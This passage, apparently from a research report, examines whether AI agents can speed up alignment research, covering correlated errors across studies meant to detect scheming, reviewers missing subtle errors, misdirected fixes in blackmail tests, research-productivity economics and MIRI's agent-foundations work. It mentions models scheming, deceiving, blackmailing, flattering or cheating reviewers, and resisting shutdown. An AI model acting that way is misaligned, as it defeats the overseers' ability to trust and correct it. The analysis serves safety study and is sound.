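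Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can check an idea, regardless of the thinking that produced it. Once someone suggests that the 1-millisecond figure measures diffusion, an experiment can probably settle the matter. The reader answered that this works only for objections that somebody raises. A person can usually check an AI reviewer's report that a paper has missed something, but a report that the paper has missed nothing contains no specific claim to check.

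This seemed to Carlsmith no worse than the problem of getting an AI to suggest better model designs, which capabilities researchers will also have to solve. He may be right that the two are about equally hard to automate, but a missed idea does more harm in alignment, where it may lead a company to trust a dishonest model.

### Ten studies, one assumption

Researchers can go wrong when they combine the results of several studies, even if each study is sound on its own. Suppose a model is scheming and ten studies look for signs of it, each with a 20% chance of missing them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss the scheming is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, and they all miss the scheming when the assumption is false, that chance is one in five.

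Suppose the team initially thought scheming as likely as not, and that the studies never raise false alarms. Ten reassuring results would look the same whether the studies' errors were independent or all came from the same assumption, but the team should put the probability of scheming at about one in ten million in the first case and one in six in the second.

Partial overlap in the studies' errors is nearly as harmful as complete overlap. Suppose the shared assumption is false only 5% of the time, and each study's own errors raise its total chance of missing the scheming to 20%.

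| Number of studies | All miss it, independent errors | All miss it, partly shared errors | All miss it, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 5.0% | 20% |

When the studies' errors are partly shared, almost all of the benefit comes from the first three studies. A team that used ten times the labor to go from ten studies to a hundred would gain almost nothing. But adding one study that did not depend on the shared assumption, with the same 20% chance of missing the scheming, would lower the chance that every study misses it from 5% to 1%, though someone would have to identify the assumption to design that study.

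Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the persona selection model, a hypothesis about why AI assistants might behave like humans. That shared assumption is easy to see, but other overlaps are less obvious. Agents built from the same model share training data and weights, human reviewers share biases, and a field may share methods. Checking the studies two at a time may also miss ways they depend on each other. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third.

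The overlap can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed models could not do this would fail at once. A team could try to simplify the problem by having an agent pick out a few key papers, but it would then have to trust the agent to choose the right ones.

A commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues compares this to how banks priced bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how strongly the loans' risks were correlated using data from a period when house prices only rose. Their models were reasonable for that period but failed together when it ended. The commenter doubts that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, since all of it shared a framing that nobody involved had an incentive to question.

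### Whether iteration would correct the error

Science can progress even when individual researchers judge poorly, because later work exposes their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues observe that this correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They fear that in alignment, correction will come too late. If researchers wrongly conclude that a model is safe, its developer may deploy it, and the harm it does could be the first clear sign of the mistake. In capabilities research, by contrast, Carlsmith notes that a developer can usually try again after a failed training run.

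He questions whether a superintelligence could take over as soon as it existed. Developers could confine it and only examine its internals, which he expects to be much easier than confining a system they also want to use. They could then run experiments on the dangerous system itself before relying on it. A human-level automated researcher, which he wants developers to build first, would also be easier to confine.

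Anthropic's work on blackmail is an example of successful iteration. Researchers found a fault in one generation of models, tried a fix, saw that it was too narrow and found a better one. The mistake was tolerable because, as Kutasov and colleagues point out, models were not yet capable enough for such failures to be catastrophic. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues added that misalignment was often easy to catch in models at the time, because their intentions tended to appear openly in their written reasoning or their deception tended to be obvious.

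Neither condition is likely to last as models improve. Fast research labor may therefore be most useful for exposing wrong directions now, while mistakes still do little harm. A developer that uses the labor mainly to build stronger models shortens the period in which it can safely learn from its errors.

### Why errors by AI researchers may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect automation to hide errors. Besides the volume of research and the correlation between agents, they mention mistakes that no human would make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. This mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer might never think to look for it. Solutions for aligning superintelligent systems may also rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

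The remaining reason is optimization pressure. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 errors and miss 26. If training on the reviewers' verdicts removes the same proportion of each kind, 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain. The reviewers then catch about 9 of these and miss 17.

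The agent's work has improved, and fewer errors get past the reviewers. But the reviewers now catch only 35% of the errors, down from 74%. If they assumed they still caught 74%, they would conclude that they had missed about 3 errors when they had actually missed 17, and their confidence in the research would rise much faster than its quality.

Errors matter more if agents also invent the metrics. At present, humans mostly define the measure of success and agents try to improve the score. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to define the measure too, in which case a flaw in a metric would spread to all the work that optimizes it. Because a metric largely determines what a team counts as progress, a hidden flaw can send a whole line of research in the wrong direction.

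Carlsmith answers that people can evaluate the process behind a piece of work as well as the work itself. A police investigator may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have made it up. Similarly, evidence about an agent's behavior and internal activity could give researchers reason to trust work they cannot fully check. Such evidence would help against agents that flatter their reviewers or cheat, but less against misdirected success, because a researcher honestly trying to solve a problem can still misunderstand it.

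Reviewers could also protect themselves by trusting AI research less. Another commenter on the work of Bowkis and colleagues expects people to know that some of this research is bad, but not which parts, and so to discount all of it. Millions of AI-generated papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. The commenter therefore sees lost productivity as a bigger problem than overconfidence. That would be better than false confidence, though it would waste much of the extra labor. This protection also depends on reviewers discounting results they welcome, and the commenter acknowledges that confirmation bias could stop them from doing so.

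### Using checkable research to check the rest

Carlsmith's main reason for optimism is that the alignment research people can check could help them evaluate the research they cannot check. Automated researchers could run many experiments on scalable oversight, meaning methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one experiment, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question that has a known answer, and the experimenters test whether a judge who does not know the answer can pick the right side. In another, researchers keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, and physicists from other specialties then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help.

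For conceptual work, where correct answers are scarce, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that they can still grade, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems too hard for them to grade.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend some experiments very similar to Carlsmith's, including tests on completed research that a model has not seen. They disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how much the results would prove. An oversight method that works on string theory may fail on a question such as whether a given experiment provides any evidence about scheming, and nobody can measure that failure directly without already being able to answer the question. Existing methods are also poorly suited to pieces of evidence that share flaws. In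 debate, for instance, the AIs break a claim into deductive steps, while a risk estimate has to combine many uncertain results whose errors may be correlated.

Experimenters can directly estimate how often reviewers notice errors by planting mistakes, because they know how many they planted. If reviewers with AI help found 40 of 50 planted mistakes, that would be evidence of a fairly high detection rate for mistakes of that kind. The estimate would be too optimistic for mistakes the experimenters had not thought of, including the unstated assumptions that make it hard to notice when successful research was aimed in the wrong direction.

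Such checks also need institutions that will carry them out and act on the results. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that structural barriers are the main limit on alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticizes the assumption that the research is limited mainly by AI capability and will therefore speed up as the risks grow. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

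The blackmail research gives this some support. The audit exposed the narrow fix because Anthropic had a test outside the training data and researchers willing to doubt a 1% failure rate. More capable agents could run more audits, but a developer that had compressed its alignment work into a few months would be under pressure to accept the 1% rate without investigating further.

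## What more research effort has bought in other fields

AI agents could multiply the labor in alignment research within a few years. Other fields have multiplied theirs by adding people over decades, and economists have tried to measure what they gained. The best-known result is about computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

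### Growth per researcher

The calculation rests on a simple ratio:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The growth rate is a percentage, so if 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and it later takes 200 to achieve the same 2% growth, research productivity has halved. To count effective researchers, the economists divide all spending on research by the average wage of highly educated workers. A laboratory that spends $20 million a year when that wage is $100,000 has 200 effective researchers, even if some of the money buys equipment.

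Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) examined the chip case in an earlier paper with the same title. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year. From 1971 to 2014 that rate barely changed, while wage-adjusted research spending by about 40 chip and equipment makers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its former level, an average decline of 6.8% a year. Industry-wide estimates of the multiple range from 8 to 26, depending on which spending counts as chip research.

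The economists found declines almost everywhere they applied the same method. For crops, the figures below count only research on better seeds. For diseases, research effort is the number of published clinical trials, and output is years of life saved.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 6.8% |
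| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 9.9% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.1% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 3.4% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 3.5% |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 7.2% |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 10.1% |
| Whole US economy | since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold | more than 5% |

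These results also depend on what counts as research effort. If it includes research on pesticides and other crop protection, the decline in research productivity for corn shrinks to 6.2% a year, and productivity for cotton rises slightly. For all cancers together, productivity fell by 5 to 6% a year when effort is measured by the number of clinical trials, but by only 0.6% a year when it is measured by the number of publications of any kind.

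### What the extra researchers bought

Although research productivity fell, chips kept improving at the same rate because the industry kept adding researchers. Bloom and colleagues model this with an equation that has the same difficulty exponent, β, as the AI Futures Model. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips, so each doubling of density raises the effort needed for the next one by about 15%. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate β at 3.4, so after productivity doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate would take more than ten times the effort.

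By this measure, chip research has the mildest diminishing returns of any case in the study. Its productivity still fell quickly because the industry went through more than 21 doublings in 43 years, and the 15% compounded with each one.

The equation also gives a rough estimate of progress without the extra researchers. If the industry had stayed at its 1971 level of effort, chip density would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, or ten doublings, and by then it would have been doubling only once every eight years. This suggests that the added labor accounted for about half of the doublings, assuming that the equation holds and that research spending caused all of the increase in density.

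### Percentages and amounts

Constant exponential growth is a demanding standard. As soon as the working paper appeared, the economist Brad DeLong (2017, *Should-Read*) accepted that ideas were getting harder to find on the paper's own specification, but asked why that specification should be the benchmark.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, uses a sales team to show why this measure is odd in *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*. A company has five salespeople who each sell $1 million a year. The next year it has ten, who also sell $1 million each, so total sales double. The year after, it has twenty and sales double again. Growth is 100% in both years, but the team is twice as large in the second. Sales productivity, if defined as growth divided by staff, has therefore halved, although each person sells as much as before. Bloom and colleagues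 acknowledge the point and say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

For chips, this choice of measure reverses the result. Transistor density rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added more than 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as in 1971.

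In fields other than chips, measuring gains in absolute amounts instead of percentages makes much less difference, and researchers got less for their effort by either measure. Corn yields at most roughly doubled, so counting bushels only reduces the 52-fold decline to about 26-fold. US productivity has nearly tripled since the 1930s if it grew at about 1.5% a year, which would reduce the 41-fold decline to about 14-fold. The medical figures already count absolute amounts. Each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one by 2006.

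Crawford accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that progress need not stall, because people also get better at finding them by adding researchers and improving their tools. Growth speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger. If ideas had become harder to find and nothing else had changed, growth would have slowed for centuries, but it sped up over the past thousand years. Cheap AI research labor would be a large addition to the research effort that pushes growth up.

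### Were ideas the problem?

In most of their data, Bloom and colleagues observe only research spending and growth, and infer from these how many ideas the research produced. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, argue that this inference works only if ideas translate into growth at a constant rate. They ask separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth.

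One study used patents as a proxy for ideas and matched them to Census Bureau records of nearly all private US employers from 1977 to 2021. Research spending roughly tripled over that period, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for inflation, rose by about half. Citations by other companies also rose per dollar, as did breakthrough patents, although the latter rose and fell sharply along the way. The study counted a patent as a breakthrough if its text differed from that of earlier patents and resembled that of later ones. When a company raised its research spending by 10%, it got about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more by the 2010s.

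The link from patents to growth held up as well. In the first five years, companies whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. In the last five years, the difference was 3.7 points. But the part of companies' growth that their own patents did not account for declined from the 1990s on. Fort and colleagues suspect that companies now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large ones have become better at keeping rivals out. An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas "might just be harder to sell."

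Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of companies. Bloom and colleagues took their company-level evidence from firms listed on the stock market. Fort and colleagues also find that patents per dollar fell among those firms. But listed firms' share of patents fell from 63% to 55%, so they became less representative of American research.

Patents are also an imperfect measure. Companies keep some inventions secret, and the ones they patent may not be the ones that matter most for growth. One of the study's own tests is also evidence against its conclusion: at a given level of research spending, the average company received fewer patents in later years. Fort and colleagues found a clear decline in only two of the 18 tests of this type they ran, but this one is the most direct. The decline did not appear when they counted citations or breakthroughs instead of patents.

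Their explanation fits the whole economy better than it fits chips. Weaker competition could hold down sales, but it is hard to see how it would make each doubling of transistor density require more research. Fort and colleagues thank Bloom and Jones for comments on the paper, but Bloom and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### Exhausted directions or badly chosen ones

Even where research productivity fell, the reason is unclear. Bloom and colleagues write in a VoxEU column that understanding why ideas are getting harder to find is more difficult than showing that they are.

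Research productivity may have declined because researchers have used up the easy finds in the directions they chose, or because they choose worse directions than they used to. Suppose a field needs 18 researchers to make the progress that one made in 1971. All 18 could be working on good directions, with each advance taking 18 times as much work. Or each advance could take no more work than it did in 1971, but 17 of the 18 researchers are working on directions that lead nowhere. Spending and growth are the same in both cases, so the measured decline in research productivity is too.

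The two fields need very different remedies. In the exhausted field, extra labor would help a lot, because there is no better direction to switch to and the remaining advances take more work. In the field with bad choices, better judgment could produce the same progress with an eighteenth of the labor, while extra labor allocated in the old way would mostly be wasted. To tell the two apart, an economist would need a record of which directions researchers tried and how each one turned out, which totals for spending and growth do not include.

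It is hard to believe that the extra research effort on chips was wasted, since an engineer can count transistors. Waste is more plausible for drugs, where a company may spend years on a compound before it fails. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues cite a suggestion by the economists Akcigit and Liu that companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends. If a company keeps a drug's failure to itself, its competitors can make the same mistake, and more research labor in separate companies would then lead to more repeats of that failure.

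A commenter on Crawford's essay blames the choice of directions more generally. The commenter says that progress in each technology follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, and that institutions keep investing near the top of the curve because they award grants for past successes. On this account, the old direction really has run out, and the mistake is to stay in it.

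Patents give some support to the idea that new directions restore progress. Fort and colleagues found a surge in breakthroughs that coincided with the personal computer and the internet. Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, as the share from companies in information and business services grew. However, new directions were opening throughout the twentieth century, and Bloom and colleagues still find a steep decline in research productivity across the economy. At least by their measure, new directions did not open fast enough to offset the decline in the old ones.

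The fall in research productivity has possible explanations other than exhausted ideas or bad choices. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams, which suggests that people need longer to learn what is already known. AI agents might largely avoid this extra learning time because they start work having already read much of the literature. Crawford adds that an idea raises measured productivity only once businesses use it, so any delay between the laboratory and the market would also look like a fall in research productivity.

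### Applying this to alignment

Alignment is a young field and may still have easy discoveries left. In cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then began to fall, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder. If alignment is at that early stage, a large increase in research labor could produce many discoveries at first, but those results would be a poor guide to what the same labor would achieve later.

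The labor would also arrive much faster than it did in these other fields. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold, while AI agents could increase the effort in alignment research tenfold within a year. Bloom and colleagues expect researchers to duplicate each other's work more if a field doubles its effort within a year than if it grows gradually.

Nobody can calculate research productivity in alignment, because the field has no agreed measure of output. The number of papers published is not a suitable one. In their medical cases, Bloom and colleagues counted publications as effort and years of life saved as output. By that method, an alignment field that published ten times as many papers would have increased its effort tenfold, but its output would still be unmeasured.

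Scores on alignment tests come closer to measuring output, but an economist using scores from Anthropic's blackmail test would have recorded the first, misdirected fix as a large rise in research productivity. Fort and colleagues could check their proxy by testing whether companies with more patents later sold more per worker, but alignment researchers have no equivalent of sales.

AI labor would also distort the measure of effort. At Anthropic's rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, dividing spending by the human wage would count 1,000 agents as only about 27 effective researchers. Almost anything they achieved would then look like a large gain in research productivity, even if most of their work was in the wrong directions.

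Economists can study chips, crops and drugs in this way because those fields produce things people can count. The same counts expose many failures, such as a new seed that does not raise yields. The evidence that more labor can make up for harder problems therefore comes mostly from fields where researchers find out that a direction has failed. It has little bearing on a field where a wrong direction can keep producing good scores.

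## How scientific fields choose and leave directions

Published papers supply part of the missing record of which directions researchers tried. Each has a topic, authors, a date and a list of citations, so economists and sociologists can follow scientists as they crowd into a topic, stay in it or move on. Most of their studies measure success by citations, but citations show how much attention a paper got, and a wrong direction can get a lot of it.

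### Crowded fields

Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that when a field publishes more papers than anyone can read, such as 100,000 a year, old ideas can become entrenched in two ways. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge each new paper by its relation to work they already know, so authors tie their papers to famous ones. New ideas also arrive so fast that they crowd each other out before any becomes widely known.

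Chu and Evans analyzed 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations. In larger fields, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations, and at 100,000 papers a year they received 16.7%. The list of the 50 most cited papers also changed less in larger fields. The correlation between consecutive years' rankings was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

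In larger fields, a smaller share of papers was also disruptive. A paper counts as disruptive if the later papers that cite it without its sources outnumber those that cite both. Highly disruptive papers are the top 5% of all papers on this measure. The last column of the table is the estimated share multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers per year | Disruptive | Highly disruptive | Number of highly disruptive papers |
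|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers therefore still has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, but they are harder to find because they make up one paper in 167 in the largest field, compared with one in 11 in the small field. If a large field is heading in a wrong direction and a few papers point this out, its researchers are less likely to come across them.

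Large fields also tend to be old, and age alone might make their rankings more stable. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself at different sizes and adjusted for the passage of time. After this adjustment, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation of rankings by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging. The rise in the raw figures was about 0.25.

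Crowding itself seems to cause part of the effect, because individual scientists changed how they cited as their fields grew. In electrical engineering, when the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%. Still, Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes. A stable list of famous papers also does not prove stagnation. A 1976 paper on a method for measuring protein has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982, and the field has made plenty of progress since then.

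### Why researchers stay where they are

Scientists also tend to choose cautious experiments. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* by treating biomedical knowledge as a network, with molecules as points and published relationships between them as links. A possible experiment is a link that nobody has established yet. It counts as important if the molecules are well connected, and difficult if they are far apart in the network.

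From 30 years of papers and patents, Rzhetsky and colleagues inferred which links between molecules scientists preferred to test. They then tried thousands of other strategies on a sample of the network of links. Scientists mostly worked close to well-known molecules and became more cautious over time. Working close to known molecules is efficient in a new field, where many nearby links are still undiscovered, but inefficient in a mature one. Under the better strategies, Science 2.0 reports, scientists would take more risks as the field matured.

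In the simulations, publishing failed experiments also speeds up discovery substantially, but a misdirected success would appear in the network as an ordinary new link. The study's measure of progress is also rough, because it tracks the network's growth rather than the value of what scientists learn. In *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, Ball says it is crude to represent research topics by molecules, though biochemistry suits the method better than most fields.

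Caution about changing direction can make sense for an individual scientist. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the impact of a new paper or patent fell steeply the further researchers moved from their earlier work. Nature Asia gives the main sample as 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015. After a large move, researchers had more trouble getting published, received fewer citations and were less likely to write a paper in the top 5% by citations. Papers about Covid-19 generally had a high impact during the pandemic, but even then researchers from more distant fields had less success with them.

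These comparisons do not show that moving causes the loss, since researchers whose work is going badly may be more likely to move. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), raised other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also thought the paper had not looked closely enough at the benefits of moving. Leaving a dead end might be the right decision even if the first paper on the new topic gets few citations.

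The pivot penalty suggests that researchers may stay in a direction even after it has visibly failed. In the ten-direction example, the team could switch directions without delay. Suppose instead that each switch requires half a year of learning, which faster labor does not shorten. If every failure is visible, the team switches 4.5 times on average, and the search takes 7.75 years instead of 5.5. Labor that is ten times faster reduces this to 2.8 years, which makes the search less than three times as fast.

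### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. It defined each subfield as the papers closest in content to one of the scientist's late papers, and compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive. This is stronger evidence than most citation studies offer, because the timing of a death usually has little to do with the state of the research.

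After a star scientist's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by about 5%, but this increase was not statistically significant. The increase among non-collaborators was largest for influential work. They published about 38% more papers that reached the top 1% by citations, but no more in the bottom quarter.

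Most of these authors were new to the subfield. They worked on its central questions but brought in newer ideas from elsewhere, and many of their papers did not cite the star. The stars had rarely had the power to keep newcomers out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review US government grants for medical research, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The number of papers by non-collaborators rose by about 18% after the death of a star who had received more grant money than the median star, compared with about 1% when the star had received less.

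In these subfields, the direction of research changed while the amount of labor stayed roughly the same, which is close to the comparison needed for AI alignment. This suggests that changing who chooses the questions can produce influential work without extra labor. It does not show that science as a whole gained, because the newcomers wrote these papers instead of papers in other subfields, and their total output did not rise. The 38% also leaves out the work of the star's collaborators, whose output was falling.

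The star scientists were not necessarily wrong. The new papers mostly added to earlier research without overturning it. Azoulay and colleagues call the consequences for society ambiguous, since a dominant leader might help a young field build on shared assumptions and methods.

The success of these newcomers doesn't necessarily contradict the pivot penalty, because the two studies measure different things. Hill and colleagues compared the results of larger and smaller moves across science. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers in particular subfields after an opening, which outsiders with a promising idea were probably the most likely to take.

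### AI tools and topics with plenty of data

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, January 2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. The study used a language model to classify papers by their titles and abstracts, and identified 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI methods. Compared with experts' labels, the model's F1 score was 0.875, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses.

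Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics.

To measure this range, Hao and colleagues had another model turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics are close together. They took random batches of papers, found the center of each batch and measured the distance to the paper farthest from it. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for others. A single unusual paper can change this distance, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, based on how evenly the papers were spread out. The narrowing appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

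Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same conventional paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many separate groups work on the same popular problems without building on one another's work. AI research gathered in the areas with the most available data. A topic's popularity and funding had almost no relation to where scientists used AI.

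The estimates of individual gains changed a great deal before publication. In a preprint with the same title, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported that scientists using AI published 67% more papers, received 3.16 times as many citations and became leaders four years earlier. The advantage remained when the published study compared scientists with similar early careers, but its authors say they cannot fully establish that AI caused it.

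The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. It does not show that science as a whole now covers fewer topics, which would be surprising because AI papers make up less than 1% of the sample. AI papers would cover a narrower range of topics even if AI had changed nobody's choice of topic, because machine learning needs data. Scientists who study questions with little data cannot easily use it, so their papers end up in the comparison group.

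*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reported more favorable results. Research using AI was more novel on two measures and received more citations in both the short and the long term. Novelty and citations were high when scientists adapted the AI to their own field instead of simply importing a tool. These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, since many papers could combine ideas in new ways and still concentrate on the same few topics.

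Both studies measure how people used AI. The most common methods in Hao and colleagues' study included support vector machines and principal component analysis, older statistical tools for finding patterns in data. Their analysis of large language models is preliminary, and neither study tested AI agents that choose their own experiments.

But the attraction of data does not depend on careers, so it could easily affect AI agents too. In alignment research, a test that gives a score plays much the same role as plentiful data. Agents can make quick progress where such tests exist, so research labor is likely to gather there. If the score is a poor proxy, the agents will succeed at the wrong things, and problems without a test will get less attention.

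### Researchers without careers

Some of the findings may not apply to AI agents, because they have no reputation to lose. The pivot penalty and the reluctance to challenge a star scientist matter to people who need jobs and grants. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) likewise attributes biomedical scientists' cautious choices to institutional and cultural pressure.

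*Why do researchers often prefer safe over risky projects?*, an article in Research Information, describes a mathematical model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom that offers another reason scientists avoid risky projects. In the model, funders cannot observe how hard scientists work or how much risk they take, and the rewards that encourage effort also discourage risk. An AI developer that keeps a full record of an agent's work has less need for such rewards.

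The people who direct AI agents still have careers, and a research leader with a hundred agents resembles a star scientist with a hundred loyal collaborators. Azoulay and colleagues studied fields in which a star had died and found that the new ideas came from outside the star's circle. Adding agents under the same leader does not bring in outsiders.

A field can also become cautious without anyone wanting it to. O'Connor (2018), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, points out that scientists with safe projects can train students to continue them, while a successful gamble is hard to repeat, so cautious research groups multiply. AI developers might create the same pattern by training each generation of agents on the kinds of research that most reliably succeeded before.

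Crowding depends mainly on how many papers are published. Chu and Evans attribute it partly to authors' desire to get published, but readers would run out of time even if no author cared about a career. If people still decide which alignment results matter, they will have a tenth as much time for each result when there are ten times as many.

Fields can also go wrong in ways that don't depend on careers or a flood of papers. Dubova (2021) simulated scientists who chose experiments in different ways and found that choosing at random worked better than following current theories, under a wide range of conditions. Random experiments gave the simulated scientists a more varied and representative set of observations. The builders of the flawed lie detector made a similar mistake by testing it only on the kind of lie they already had in mind. Choosing experiments at random would be expensive if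 each one required training a large model, but cheap agents could run some experiments chosen without regard to theory.

Fast communication can also narrow a search. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) organized 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on difficult statistical problems, and varied how efficiently information could travel within each group. The groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions, probably because good early answers spread more slowly and people had longer to explore alternatives.

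A developer could apply this by keeping teams of agents apart for part of a project, though they would repeat some work. Separating them would help less if all the agents came from the same model and started with the same ideas. The data scientists could also tell which of two solutions was better and adopt it, but separate teams of alignment researchers might come back with several different answers, each of which did well on its own team's test.

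## Theoretical alignment agendas that were abandoned

Some alignment organizations have published their reasons for giving up a research direction, information that citation records seldom provide. Two of the longest histories concern the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and iterated amplification, a training scheme that Paul Christiano proposed.

### A mathematical theory of agents

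MIRI began to concentrate on the mathematics of idealized agents in 2013. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the assumption behind this work, that people could not be justifiably confident in a smarter-than-human AI without first describing exactly what problem it has to solve.

MIRI used chess to illustrate the kind of theory it wanted for general intelligence. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of all possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating.

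Existing theories treated an agent as separate from its surroundings, connected to them only by inputs and outputs. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world it reasons about, and may have to reason about successors smarter than itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that an agent relying on formal proof cannot prove its own reasoning consistent, so it cannot verify a successor that reasons the same way. Another problem was finding preferences that would make an agent shut down when someone pressed a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press.

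Soares and Fallenstein chose these problems partly because they thought people could not safely delegate them to AI. An AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers is poorly suited to research on removing that incentive. They also accepted the risk that work started so early would turn out to be irrelevant.

The team did get results, including logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Nate Soares's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that machine-learning researchers did not use such theories and were not supposed to. The aim was "deconfusion", which roughly means being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense.

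Progress in theoretical alignment research is hard to measure, but Scott Garrabrant, who led this work at MIRI, predicted how much progress the team would make in five areas in 2018 and later graded the published results. The results fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. On the problem of how an agent can model a world that contains it, he had predicted modest progress but judged the published progress to be limited. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), the grades are a poor guide to overall progress because the team withheld more of its work than he had expected. MIRI registered no predictions for 2019.

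Even perfectly accurate grades would not have shown whether solving the problems helps anyone align a real AI. A low grade could mean that a problem was hard.

### A bet on more engineers

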